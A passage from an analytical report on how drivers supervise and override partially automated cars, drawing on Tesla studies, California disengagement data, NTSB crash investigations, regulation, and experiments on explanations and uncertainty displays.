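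Autopilot in these cars used steering wheel movement to check whether drivers were paying attention. If it detected no movement, it first showed a message and a flashing blue light. If the driver still did nothing, it added tones, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Mueller and colleagues counted 3,858 of these reminders in 12,161 miles. Reminders that ended at the silent first stage rose from an estimated 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore a reminder before the car made a noise.

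In the recordings around the silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

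After the first week, the silent reminders were about 0.4 seconds shorter because drivers responded sooner. But drivers whose hands were off the wheel took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back, as long in the fourth week as in the first. This is not an emergency reaction time, because a silent message is less urgent than a car leaving its lane.

Sixteen reminders ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver. Nine of the lockouts came in the first week and only one in the fourth, which Mueller and colleagues take as a sign that the penalty works. Because most of the lockouts involved one person, the decline is weak evidence about drivers in general.

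These drivers learned from the machine, but mostly about its reminders. Nothing in the study shows that they became better at telling its sound manoeuvres from its faults. If they watched the road less, they probably missed more of both. Mueller and colleagues did not count overrides, so they cannot confirm this.

The recordings have other limits. The researchers analysed only the time around reminders, when drivers were more likely than usual to be inattentive. A reminder also does not prove inattention, because in 52% of the silent ones the driver already had a hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the sensor. The participants were new to both the car and Autopilot, and a month is too short to show what their long-term habits would be. But Mueller and colleagues cite studies of other drivers and systems that also found more multitasking with automation, so the pattern is probably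 not unique to Tesla.

### Test drivers in California

Test drivers have different reasons to take over than ordinary drivers. Companies pay them to watch the car, train them to intervene and tell them when to do so. California requires companies testing cars at Level 3 or above to report each year how often a person or the system ended automated driving because of a technical failure or a safety concern.

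*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, analyses the reports for 2022 and 2023. Humans started 7,279 of the 8,216 disengagements in 2022 and 5,495 of the 6,562 in 2023, or 86% over the two years. Drivers often stepped in only as a precaution, because they had been told to disengage if they had any doubt.

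The 86% is the share of disengagements that humans started, not an error rate. It can rise when the car improves. For example, if engineers fixed every fault that made the system switch itself off, humans would start 100% of the disengagements.

Disengagements per mile also don't measure how often a car makes mistakes, because the count includes unneeded overrides and leaves out mistakes the driver missed. Suppose two cars each make ten mistakes over the same distance. One test driver catches all ten and also steps in 90 times when the car was right, so the company reports 100 disengagements. The other catches five mistakes, misses five and never steps in otherwise, so the company reports five. The second car's disengagement rate is 20 times lower because its driver was less careful.

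Differences between companies make the totals even harder to interpret. Apple alone submitted about 73% of the reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023. Khan and colleagues attribute 30% of the 2022 disengagements to errors in planning the car's path, but only 9% of those in 2023. Between the two years, some companies joined or left, and others changed their software, routes or the way they described events. The fall is therefore not evidence that cars got better at planning.

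The explanations also give little detail. The 14,778 reports contain only 542 distinct descriptions because companies reused the same wording. In an earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarize, the researchers had to discard about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements reported between 2014 and 2018 because the two companies that reported them had described every human intervention as "operator takeover".

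Companies do not agree on which disengagements to report. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in, and disregards the disengagement if nothing bad would have followed. In such a simulation, engineers reconstruct the scene from the car's recordings, remove the driver's action and let the software continue from that point. The override was unneeded if the simulated car stops safely, and correct if it hits something.

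Other road users are hard to model. A cyclist who swerved when the test driver braked might have ridden straight on if the car had kept going, so the engineers cannot just replay the cyclist's recorded path. They have to model what the cyclist would have done, and a small change in that model could turn a near miss into a collision. The company is also judging its own car. Still, this method is the most direct way to separate the two kinds of override, and the filtered count is closer to the number of mistakes the car made. The overrides that a company discards are the best record of how often trained supervisors interrupt a car that was right, but the company leaves them out of its published total.

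Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million* (2026). The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies, but people still use them that way. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, says Nuro's cars could not go 700 miles without human intervention, while Waymo's went nearly 20,000 miles and Zoox's went 60,000. Nuro's cars may well have been worse, but a company would also rank higher if it discarded more disengagements or told its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

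The DMV proposed to replace these reports with more precise measures. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes the new rules, which the state adopted in April 2026 and is introducing in stages. Companies must report system failures, stuck vehicles and hard braking. In the DMV's proposal, braking counts as hard if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and cuts the car's speed by at least 3 metres per second, on roads with a limit of at least 35 mph. This threshold is the same for every company. A nervous test driver could still add to the count by braking hard, but not by taking over gently.

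### The reasons drivers give

Recordings rarely show why a driver took over. Nordhoff and De Winter asked 103 Tesla users in video interviews whether they disengaged the automation and why. Of these users, 82% used both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and the rest used only Autopilot. The final list included only reasons that came up at least five times.

Many drivers took over because they expected the car to fail. One owner, waiting to turn left through a gap in oncoming traffic, would press the accelerator rather than rely on the car, because "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out." The same owner was puzzled when the car stopped for no reason, but would want to intervene only if other cars were around. Another would let the car drive however it did on an empty freeway at two in the morning, but usually disengaged the system in traffic. Both were considering how bad a mistake would be as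 well as how likely it was, as in the swerving example.

Other drivers objected to manoeuvres that seemed unnatural. One took over in corners because "it doesn't drive like me", even though the car would probably have got round safely. Drivers in the simulator studies often misjudged their own style, so feeling that a car drives differently is an unreliable test of whether a manoeuvre is sound. But the complaint fits Wang and Zhou's finding that takeovers become more likely when a car brakes later than a person would.

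Some overrides had little to do with the driver's own safety. One owner switched FSD Beta off near a woman with a dog because it might make a foolish turn in front of her, not because it was likely to hit them. Another felt ashamed when the car signalled and other drivers made room for a lane change it then did not need. A third said most of their disengagements came from concern about how other drivers would feel. Such overrides can still be sensible, since a confused or angry driver behind is also a hazard. Several owners feared being hit from behind.

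Passengers also influenced whether drivers used the automation. Several owners did not use it with family in the car, and one said his wife had threatened divorce if he used FSD Beta with her again. Passengers feel the car's jerky movements but have no control, and some never saw the system at its best because the driver had stopped using it with them in the car.

Drivers also mentioned wanting to go faster, enjoying driving and being tired. Some owners found supervising FSD Beta harder work than driving, so being tired could be a reason to turn it off rather than use it. One switched the system off at the end of the day to avoid the stress of wondering whether it would slow down in the middle of an intersection.

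Some disengagements were accidental. Owners described switching the system off when they turned the wheel a little too hard to show that they were paying attention. One pointed out that if the car jerks the wheel while the driver is holding it, the driver's hands automatically disengage the system. A log would record this as an override, even if the driver had no opinion about the manoeuvre. The force needed to disengage the system depends on the steering design, which also affects how willing drivers are to intervene.

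Several owners stopped using the automation for a time after a bad experience. One stopped for about a month after the car braked from 80 mph to 40 on a clear interstate and a car behind nearly hit it. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found, although even a small chance of this happening again may have been too dangerous with traffic close behind.

Software updates complicate the comparison because they change the car that the driver has been judging. One owner tried each new version on the same stretches of road, gave up on it if it did something really bad there a few times, and tried again after the next update. It is reasonable to judge each version afresh when past experience may no longer apply, but this owner was unusually diligent, which reflects who took part in the study. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited participants through Tesla forums and social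 media, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They were probably more curious about the system's limits than most owners and more willing to put up with its faults.

### Letting an odd manoeuvre run

Some drivers did wait to see what the car would do. One said that FSD Beta often braked later than they would when traffic ahead slowed quickly. They were "pretty sure it would stop" but braked themselves about 80% of the time. If the car would have stopped, most of these overrides were unnecessary, as the driver expected. They braked to be certain, and a little extra braking has almost no downside unless another vehicle is close behind.

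Another owner approached a stop sign at 45 mph to test whether the car would obey it. The car ran the sign and stopped on the far side. The owner could find this out only by deliberately not taking over at the junction, a risk that a cautious driver would not have taken.

Most drivers judged whether they had needed to intervene only after doing so. One took over during a turn and later thought the car would probably have completed it. A passenger agreed, but said it had looked scary. Another driver, who faced a head-on collision at 40 mph, believed the car would have corrected itself but was unwilling to rely on it. Nordhoff and De Winter acknowledge that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. The drivers' hindsight cannot establish whether they were, because the drivers had no more information about what the car would have done than they had at the time.

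A few owners wondered whether the car had detected something they had missed. One said that when the car wobbled in its lane for no apparent reason, it made them anxious because "you think there's something I didn't see", perhaps a cat. They worried that they might then steer too far and hit another vehicle. Giving the car credit for its sensors added to this driver's worry rather than leading them to accept its movements calmly.

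Another owner checked whether their car had swerved for a reason. The swerve was strong enough to bend their wrist and pull their arm off the armrest. They saved the dashcam video and went back to look for a person or an animal they might have missed, but found nothing. As far as the camera could show, the assumption that the car had detected something was wrong.

None of the owners whom Nordhoff and De Winter quote on these points describes discovering a hidden hazard after the car made an odd manoeuvre. This is only weak evidence that such hazards are rare, because the researchers asked why people disengage the automation, which encourages people to describe its faults. Owners also could not have reported a hazard if they let the car swerve and never learned that it had avoided something.

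In the interviews, drivers most clearly learned about particular places. One owner switched Autopilot off before a freeway corner where the map was wrong, drove round it and switched the system back on. Another cancelled the car's attempts to enter the same bus lane on every commute. A third noted the intersections where FSD Beta hesitated and was ready to take over there the next time. Like Go players studying openings, these drivers met the same situation repeatedly and could compare what happened. Their trust matched the car's abilities more closely at those spots, but they had mainly learned where to override it. Their accounts don't show that they became better at judging surprises on unfamiliar roads, and several did not use FSD Beta there.

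### Newer versions of Tesla's software

The interviews concern an early version of Tesla's software, with which some owners could not go ten minutes without intervening. Tesla now calls the system FSD (Supervised), and its published safety figures count collisions. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reports Tesla's claim of about 5.1 million miles per major collision with the system engaged, compared with about 0.7 million for the US benchmark. It cautions that a firm conclusion would require fair comparisons between cars, drivers and roads.

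These figures describe the car and its driver together. If the car steers towards a lorry and the driver pulls it back, Tesla still counts those miles as collision-free. The same total could come from a car that rarely errs, or from one that errs often but whose drivers catch nearly every mistake. Owners of the first car could safely let it complete more of its surprising manoeuvres than owners of the second.

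*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* therefore recommends tracking interventions and near misses as well as collisions. California's reports suggest that counting interventions alone would not be enough. All companies would need to use the same definition of an intervention, and each case would need to be replayed, with the unneeded overrides published as well as the correct ones.

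## Crash investigations and the rules on driver supervision

Most overrides leave no record outside the car, but when a driver fails to override and somebody dies, investigators may spend two years reconstructing the last few seconds before the crash. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates these crashes to determine their probable causes, but does not assign fault or legal liability. Its findings on four fatal crashes help show whether the drivers failed to look, looked but expected the car to act, or acted too late.

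### Where the drivers were looking

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the car as a modified Volvo with Uber's experimental automation switched on and an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. At 39 mph, the car covered about 35 centimetres in that time.

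The operator acted too late only because she had not been looking. AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* reports that Uber's system could not brake automatically, so she had to brake herself, which made her attention even more important.

Six years later, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using hands-free BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles eight days apart. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford rear-ended a Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, away. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda.

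The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked back and forth between the navigation screen and the road. The NTSB gives his total time looking at the road as no more than 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. He did not brake or steer, and he later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

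BlueCruise warned the San Antonio driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, but classified him as attentive during the last five seconds. The system warns drivers after they have looked away for five seconds, but restarts the count whenever its camera detects a glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.9 seconds and glanced up for 0.2 would never get a warning, despite looking away 96% of the time.

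In Philadelphia, the Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stopped car, killing two people. Its camera recorded the driver's gaze as directed ahead throughout the last five seconds, but a still image taken two seconds before the impact shows her left hand on the steering wheel, holding what looks like a phone in her line of sight. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using it, so she may not have been watching the stopped car and waiting for the Ford to brake, as the gaze record alone would suggest. The NTSB also estimated her blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal standard for impairment. According to Newsday, prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

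The NTSB attributes both drivers' inattention partly to overreliance on BlueCruise. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. People also look at navigation screens and phones while driving ordinary cars, and investigators had no record of how these two drove without automation. The San Antonio driver declined an NTSB interview through his lawyer, and the agency could not interview the Philadelphia driver.

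If overreliance contributed, it probably did so before the hazard appeared, when the drivers judged that they could safely look away. The drivers in the Volvo track experiments, by contrast, hit an obstacle they were watching. Crash records could easily miss that kind of failure, because a camera can show that a driver faced the road but not what the driver noticed or expected.

### A hazard the cruise control was designed to ignore

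The Fords' adaptive cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, even when the sensors have detected them. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and braking for them endangers the traffic behind. Yet BlueCruise allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a driver can have their hands off the wheel while the cruise control will not slow down for a stopped car in the lane.

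Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still have braked the car. But Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at high speed in the dark. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stopped car 0.4 seconds before impact, and the detection confidence was still too low to trigger braking.

The less often a car brakes without cause, the stronger the evidence of a hazard when it does brake. But if it avoids needless braking by ignoring some real hazards, its failure to brake is weaker evidence that the road is clear. Over months of smooth driving, an owner could learn that the car brakes for good reason without discovering that its cruise control would not slow for a stopped vehicle at motorway speeds.

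The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash avoidance system, but it does not state the 65 mph limit. Ford responded to the investigation by pointing out that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise," KTVZ reported. That finding is consistent with what happened, because cruise control that does not respond to a stopped car at 75 mph is working as Ford designed it.

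### An error the driver had caught before

On 23 March 2018, an Apple engineer was driving to work through Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X on Autopilot. The car steered into the paved triangle between the lanes where an exit split off to the left, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph, killing him. For about six seconds before the crash, roughly since entering the triangle, the car had not detected his hands on the wheel, and he did not brake or steer.

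NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) concludes that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. Phone records show the game open on the screen and heavy data use in the last 11.5 minutes before the crash, but they cannot show whether he was holding the phone.

He already knew about the fault. Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning." The car's records show two similar leftward movements, on 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place. Both times his hands were on the wheel and he steered back within two seconds. The records had no GPS positions, so investigators inferred the location from his routine.

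This driver had learned where to intervene, like the Tesla owners who had memorized the corners and junctions where their cars went wrong. But knowing this helped only if he was paying attention when the car got there. The game had also been open at 9:03 a.m. on 19 March, when he caught the error. Investigators could not tell whether he had put the phone down before the junction that day.

The car's alerts were too slow to help. In the conditions at the time, Autopilot would give its first visual alert only after three minutes without detecting the driver's hands, and he had about six seconds left before the crash. It had given two visual alerts earlier in the final stretch of automated driving, one of which was followed by an audible alert.

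| Crash | The car's error | Where the driver was looking | Driver's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Did not brake for a pedestrian | At a phone | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | Probably at a phone | None |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Did not brake for a stopped car | Mostly at the navigation screen | None |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Did not brake for a stopped car | Ahead, but probably at a phone | None |

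In three of these four crashes, the car did nothing when it should have braked. In the other, in Mountain View, the car made an unexpected movement, but the driver probably didn't see it. None of the crashes therefore clearly shows a driver noticing something odd, assuming that the car was right and letting it continue.

### A driver who did take over

Raffi Krikorian used to run Uber's self-driving-car division, where his team trained human drivers to intervene when a car made a mistake. In *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, an essay in *The Atlantic*, Krikorian (2026) describes a crash in his own Tesla Model X while Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, was driving him and his children through residential streets in the Bay Area.

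During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. The crash left him with a concussion and destroyed the car, but his children were unharmed.

This is one driver's account, and Krikorian acknowledges that his memory is hazy, that he pieced some of the story together from what his son saw, and that he does not know what the system was doing or why. He also says he had his hands on the wheel but had grown used to monitoring the car instead of steering it.

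The driver's override could have been correct but too late, if the car was already heading for the wall, or it could have caused the crash, if the car would have completed the turn. Nobody can tell which without a reconstruction from the car's data.

Krikorian believes that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly perfect. A car that often makes mistakes keeps its driver alert, and a perfect car would need no supervision, but the driver of a nearly perfect car has to watch for errors that almost never happen. His own car had driven for three years without a serious fault. He had first used the system mainly on highways, then tried it on a local road, where it worked well enough that using it became a habit.

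He cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control. He also says that drivers need five to eight seconds to re-engage mentally after an automated system returns control, even if they put their hands on the wheel at once.

DSHR's Blog (2026) adds that drivers lose practice as well as attention. As cars come closer to driving themselves everywhere, drivers get less experience of taking over, so gradual improvement makes the handover harder.

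These are good reasons to expect drivers to miss a larger share of the car's errors as it improves, but the car also makes fewer errors, so it may not crash more often. In a hypothetical example, a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one in 100 of them, so one error goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. If engineers cut the errors to one every 10,000 miles and the driver starts to miss one in ten, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. The improvement makes the car and driver together more dangerous only if the driver misses more than one in ten.

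Krikorian's claim holds only if drivers' attention deteriorates faster than the car improves. Neither his crash nor the four that the NTSB investigated can show whether this happens, because nobody knows how many errors other drivers caught.

### What crash investigations leave out

A crash draws attention to the one occasion when supervision failed. The Mountain View driver's two earlier overrides became public only because investigators examined his car's records after his fatal crash on 23 March. The NTSB reviewed only one morning hour on each of 15 days, so he may have caught the error more often than its report shows.

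Unneeded overrides are even less likely to appear in crash investigations, because a driver who overrides a sound manoeuvre without crashing has nothing to report.

Overrides that cause harm can appear in crash records, but they are hard to recognize. The driver is steering when the crash happens, so it may look like an ordinary driving mistake. Krikorian notes that his car's logs would show him turning the wheel, but they would not necessarily show whether he needed to.

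His is the only crash described here in which an override may have made things worse. The Philadelphia investigation still shows that an evasive manoeuvre can go wrong even when a driver has good reason for it. Shortly before the Ford arrived, another driver swerved round the same stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers. She was unhurt, but a driver who overrides a car's automation by swerving at the last moment also risks losing control.

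Investigators also lack data on the crashes they do examine. The San Antonio car saved no record of what its sensors detected, perhaps because the crash cut power to the part that records it. Federal rules do not require carmakers to record how a Level 2 system behaved. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that the crash data NHTSA collects from carmakers are probably incomplete.

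The severity of a crash is also a poor measure of the mistake behind it. The barrier in Mountain View had a cushion to absorb the force of a collision, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and nobody had replaced it. That car's driver had entered the same triangle at more than 75 mph and survived. In the NTSB's view, the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working. His failure to override the system would have been just as serious a lapse, but it would probably have attracted much less attention.

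### What US rules ask of drivers and carmakers

Drivers of Level 2 cars must supervise them, and Ford tells owners in its manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. California prohibits drivers from holding and operating a phone, even when the car is steering.

Carmakers' duties are less specific. No federal standard states how well a Level 2 car must monitor its driver. In 2020, after the Mountain View investigation, the NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked NHTSA to develop such a standard with SAE International and then make it compulsory. The NTSB considered Tesla's steering-wheel check an ineffective way to tell whether a driver was engaged. In 2026 it again asked NHTSA to require monitoring that would minimize inattention and misuse.

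The BlueCruise investigation also produced specific requests to Ford. The NTSB wants its new cars to

- add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, so that a brief look ahead no longer clears the record;
- distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is looking at a phone held in front of it;
- keep automatic emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is driving;
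- limit how far above the speed limit the system will go.

The first two would address the weaknesses that the San Antonio and Philadelphia drivers exposed. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. At the end of March 2026, NHTSA had three pending investigations into BlueCruise, according to the journalist Shepardson.

Other rules would reduce how much depends on the driver. From September 2029, most new cars in the US will need automatic emergency braking that can avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the system will only have to brake, with no minimum reduction in speed. The San Antonio car was travelling at about 74 mph, so the rule would not have required it to avoid the crash.

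Even partial braking could save lives, though. The NTSB estimates that a car traveling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. It cites an analysis of US crash data in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

Drunk drivers may be unable to supervise the car even if they are looking at the road. In 2021, Congress ordered a rule, due by November 2024, requiring new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. The government missed that deadline, and under NHTSA's published schedule, the agency would still be analysing public comments until November 2026.

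Test cars need other safeguards because a company chooses the operator, the route and the length of the shift. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that developers submit a safety assessment to NHTSA before testing on public roads. It also recommended that states require an application describing how the company will manage the risks, including inattentive operators. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists both, along with a recommendation that Uber's division complete a safety management system. The agency closed that last recommendation in 2024.

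### Responsibility and meaningful human control

A person can be legally responsible for a car without having much control over it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to relevant human reasons and relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the system's behavior be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for that behavior.

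Tracking can fail while a driver is still legally in charge. In the Mountain View crash, the car's steering responded neither to the driver's wish to stay in his lane nor to the concrete barrier ahead. Overriding the car would have restored tracking, as overriding it had twice before.

*A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, Delft, 2024) uses existing interviews with users of Tesla's FSD Beta to compare tracking, or whether the car does what drivers have reason to want, with how safe drivers felt. Drivers generally felt safer and trusted the car more when it tracked their reasons. When it failed to do so in dangerous situations, they always reported low trust and feeling unsafe. But failures in braking and changing lanes did not always make them feel unsafe, so a driver's sense of safety is an imperfect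 guide to whether the car is under meaningful control.

Tracing is harder to apply to the San Antonio crash. The driver was responsible for watching the road, and the NTSB believed that he understood how BlueCruise worked and what its limitations were. But the manual did not say that the cruise control would ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford's engineers knew this because they had designed it that way. Tracing the crash only to the driver would leave out the engineers, who best understood why the car did not slow down.

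One argument against relying on drivers' legal responsibility is that drivers may be unable to supervise the car. To prevent a crash, a supervisor has to notice the error, work out what is wrong and act in time. If the car's design makes an ordinary person unlikely to still be paying attention after hours without an error, naming that person as the supervisor settles whom to blame but does not provide supervision. Krikorian uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for this position, in which the human absorbs the blame for a failure in a complex system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

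Green's *Death By Uber 4* makes a similar objection to the Tempe findings. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and treated Uber's failings as contributory. Green considers the operator's loss of vigilance inevitable, because the car had already completed the test route 72 times without trouble. His criticism applies most strongly to Uber, which could have changed the operator's working conditions or enabled the car to brake.

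"Inevitable" is too strong if it means that the operator could not have done otherwise. Attention may drift involuntarily on a monotonous route, but watching a television programme on a phone is a choice. The drivers in Mountain View and San Antonio also had several seconds in which an attentive person could have acted. A driver can be at fault for such a lapse even when a company is also at fault for creating the conditions that made it predictable.

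Courts have begun to divide responsibility in this way. Krikorian describes a Florida wrongful-death case in which a jury found Tesla partly liable for a crash and awarded the plaintiffs $243 million. He also reports that BYD, a Chinese carmaker, promised in July 2025 to pay for damage caused by its self-parking feature, without involving the driver's insurance. The promise gives BYD a direct financial reason to prevent errors, although parking is much slower and easier to insure than motorway driving.

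Defenders of the present rules can reply that imperfect supervision can still save lives. If monitoring makes drivers look up more often, they will catch some errors they would otherwise have missed, and a clear legal duty may discourage some drivers from picking up a phone.

A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, indirectly supports this. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers in manual control took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, and they crashed more often. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, they responded in 1.5 seconds on average, and none crashed. Monitoring that shortened drivers' glances away from the road should therefore prevent some collisions. BlueCruise, however, gave its first warning after five seconds, about three times the 1.6 seconds in the simulator study.

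There is less evidence that legal duties keep drivers attentive. California's ban on handheld phones did not stop the Mountain View driver from opening a game on his commute every day that week, and his wife remembered someone telling him to keep his hands on the wheel. But crashes are a misleading sample here too, because they exclude the cases in which a warning or the fear of prosecution made a driver look up in time. Measuring that benefit would require comparing crash rates under stricter and looser monitoring for similar cars, roads and drivers.

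## Trials of ways to match trust to the car's abilities

Carmakers can try to improve drivers' decisions by explaining what the car does, showing when its decisions are uncertain, preparing drivers better or changing how the car and driver share control. Such a measure works if drivers miss fewer of the car's errors without interrupting more of its sound manoeuvres. A measure that only makes drivers warier or more relaxed reduces one of these mistakes but increases the other.

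Suppose a car makes 100 manoeuvres that surprise its driver, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The invented figures below compare a general warning that the car makes mistakes with a display that shows vehicles in the blind spot.

| | Wrong manoeuvres overridden (of 20) | Right manoeuvres overridden (of 80) | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either measure | 10 | 16 | 0.84 |
| After the general warning | 15 | 35 | 0.83 |
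| With the blind-spot display | 15 | 16 | 1.52 |

Both measures lead the driver to catch five more errors, but the warning also causes 19 more unneeded overrides. The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they act:

*d′* = z(share of wrong manoeuvres overridden) − z(share of right manoeuvres overridden)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The warning makes the driver more suspicious but no better at spotting errors, so *d′* stays almost the same. Few trials in cars count both kinds of mistake, and many record only how much people say they trust the car.

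### Telling drivers what the car is doing and why

A message about a manoeuvre can describe the action ("moving left"), give the reason ("truck on the right") or do both. Koo and colleagues compared these options in a driving simulator in 2015. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that study drove more safely when the message gave both, but preferred messages that gave only the reason.

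Kaufman and colleagues tested what happens when the car's explanation is wrong. They showed 232 people short videos of a simulated automated car dealing with situations such as a pedestrian in the road or a vehicle cutting in. Each participant saw nine situations, each with three explanations. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, one explanation was correct, one gave the right action but the wrong reason (a cyclist), and one got both wrong (the car was merging right because of a cyclist).

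After each video, participants rated the car and chose whether they would rely on it in that situation or take control.

| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Confidence in its driving (0–10) | Would rely on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.59 | 5.16 | 37% |
| Wrong reason | 3.48 | 3.68 | 24% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.71 | 2.84 | 16% |

The car drove identically in all three versions, and the researchers excluded three situations in which it drove imperfectly. Taking control would therefore usually have been unnecessary, but wrong explanations made people more inclined to do it. Participants lost even more confidence when the announced action would have caused an accident.

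Wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of the driving, which surprised Kaufman and colleagues. The reaction is reasonable, because a car that announces a merge while braking has a fault, and a passenger can't know that the fault affects only the announcements.

The experiment doesn't show whether a correct explanation is better than none, because every video included an explanation. Participants also saw each situation three times with conflicting explanations, which must have made the errors more noticeable. They were mostly young, with an average age of 23.6, and had no car to override. Even with correct explanations, 63% said they would rather take control.

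They were less willing to rely on the car in situations they rated as more harmful, but more willing in those they rated as harder to drive in. The second result fits Lee and Moray's idea that people compare the machine's ability with their own.

### How a false explanation can make a bad manoeuvre acceptable

Participants could easily spot the errors in these videos because the pedestrian was in plain view. A claim about a hidden hazard is harder for a driver to check. Suppose the pickup on the motorway follows a false lane marking to the left while its display reads "Moving away from truck." The driver knows that the pickup moves away from trucks, so the message sounds right. The driver may therefore not check the mirror, and the pickup continues towards the line.

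People often accept such claims. Kaufman and colleagues cite work by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in a system's explanations and believe the system. Cabitza and colleagues attributed this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression leads people to assume the details are right too. An owner whose car has driven well for months has good reason to think well of it overall.

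The more often a message appears when there is no hazard, the less it should reassure the driver. In the earlier example, the probability of a hazard when the worse car swerved was about 0.15. Suppose the display reports a truck after 95% of swerves made for a hazard and 5% of swerves made without one. The message is then 19 times as likely when there is a hazard as when there is none, and it raises the probability of a hazard to about 0.78.

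But if the same faulty detection causes both the swerve and the message, the message will appear whether or not there is a truck, and the probability will stay at 0.15. A driver who mistakes the second kind of message for the first will follow a swerve that is probably groundless. Fluent wording doesn't change the probability, though it may strongly influence the driver.

A message is safer if it helps the driver look for the hazard. "Adjusting for safety" gives the driver nothing to check, but a driver who gets the message "Truck on the right" knows which mirror to use. A camera image of the truck would be better still.

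Kaufman and colleagues tested wrong explanations of correct driving, as did Andersen and colleagues, whose simulated car gave false reports by voice. Both experiments show how wrong explanations can make people reject good driving. Neither tested a bad manoeuvre with a convincing explanation, so the opposite danger, that a false explanation makes people accept bad driving, is inferred from the reasoning above and from research on other AI systems.

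### Showing when the car is unsure

Alternatively, the car can show how uncertain it is and leave the driver to find out why. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested this in a simulator with a highly automated car whose reliability varied. Some participants saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain, and the others did not. All had other tasks to do during the drive.

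When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept more time between themselves and a collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet they rated it as more trustworthy. Warning people about a car's limits therefore need not lower their trust. The drivers with the symbol may have trusted the car more because they could rely on it to signal when they should pay attention.

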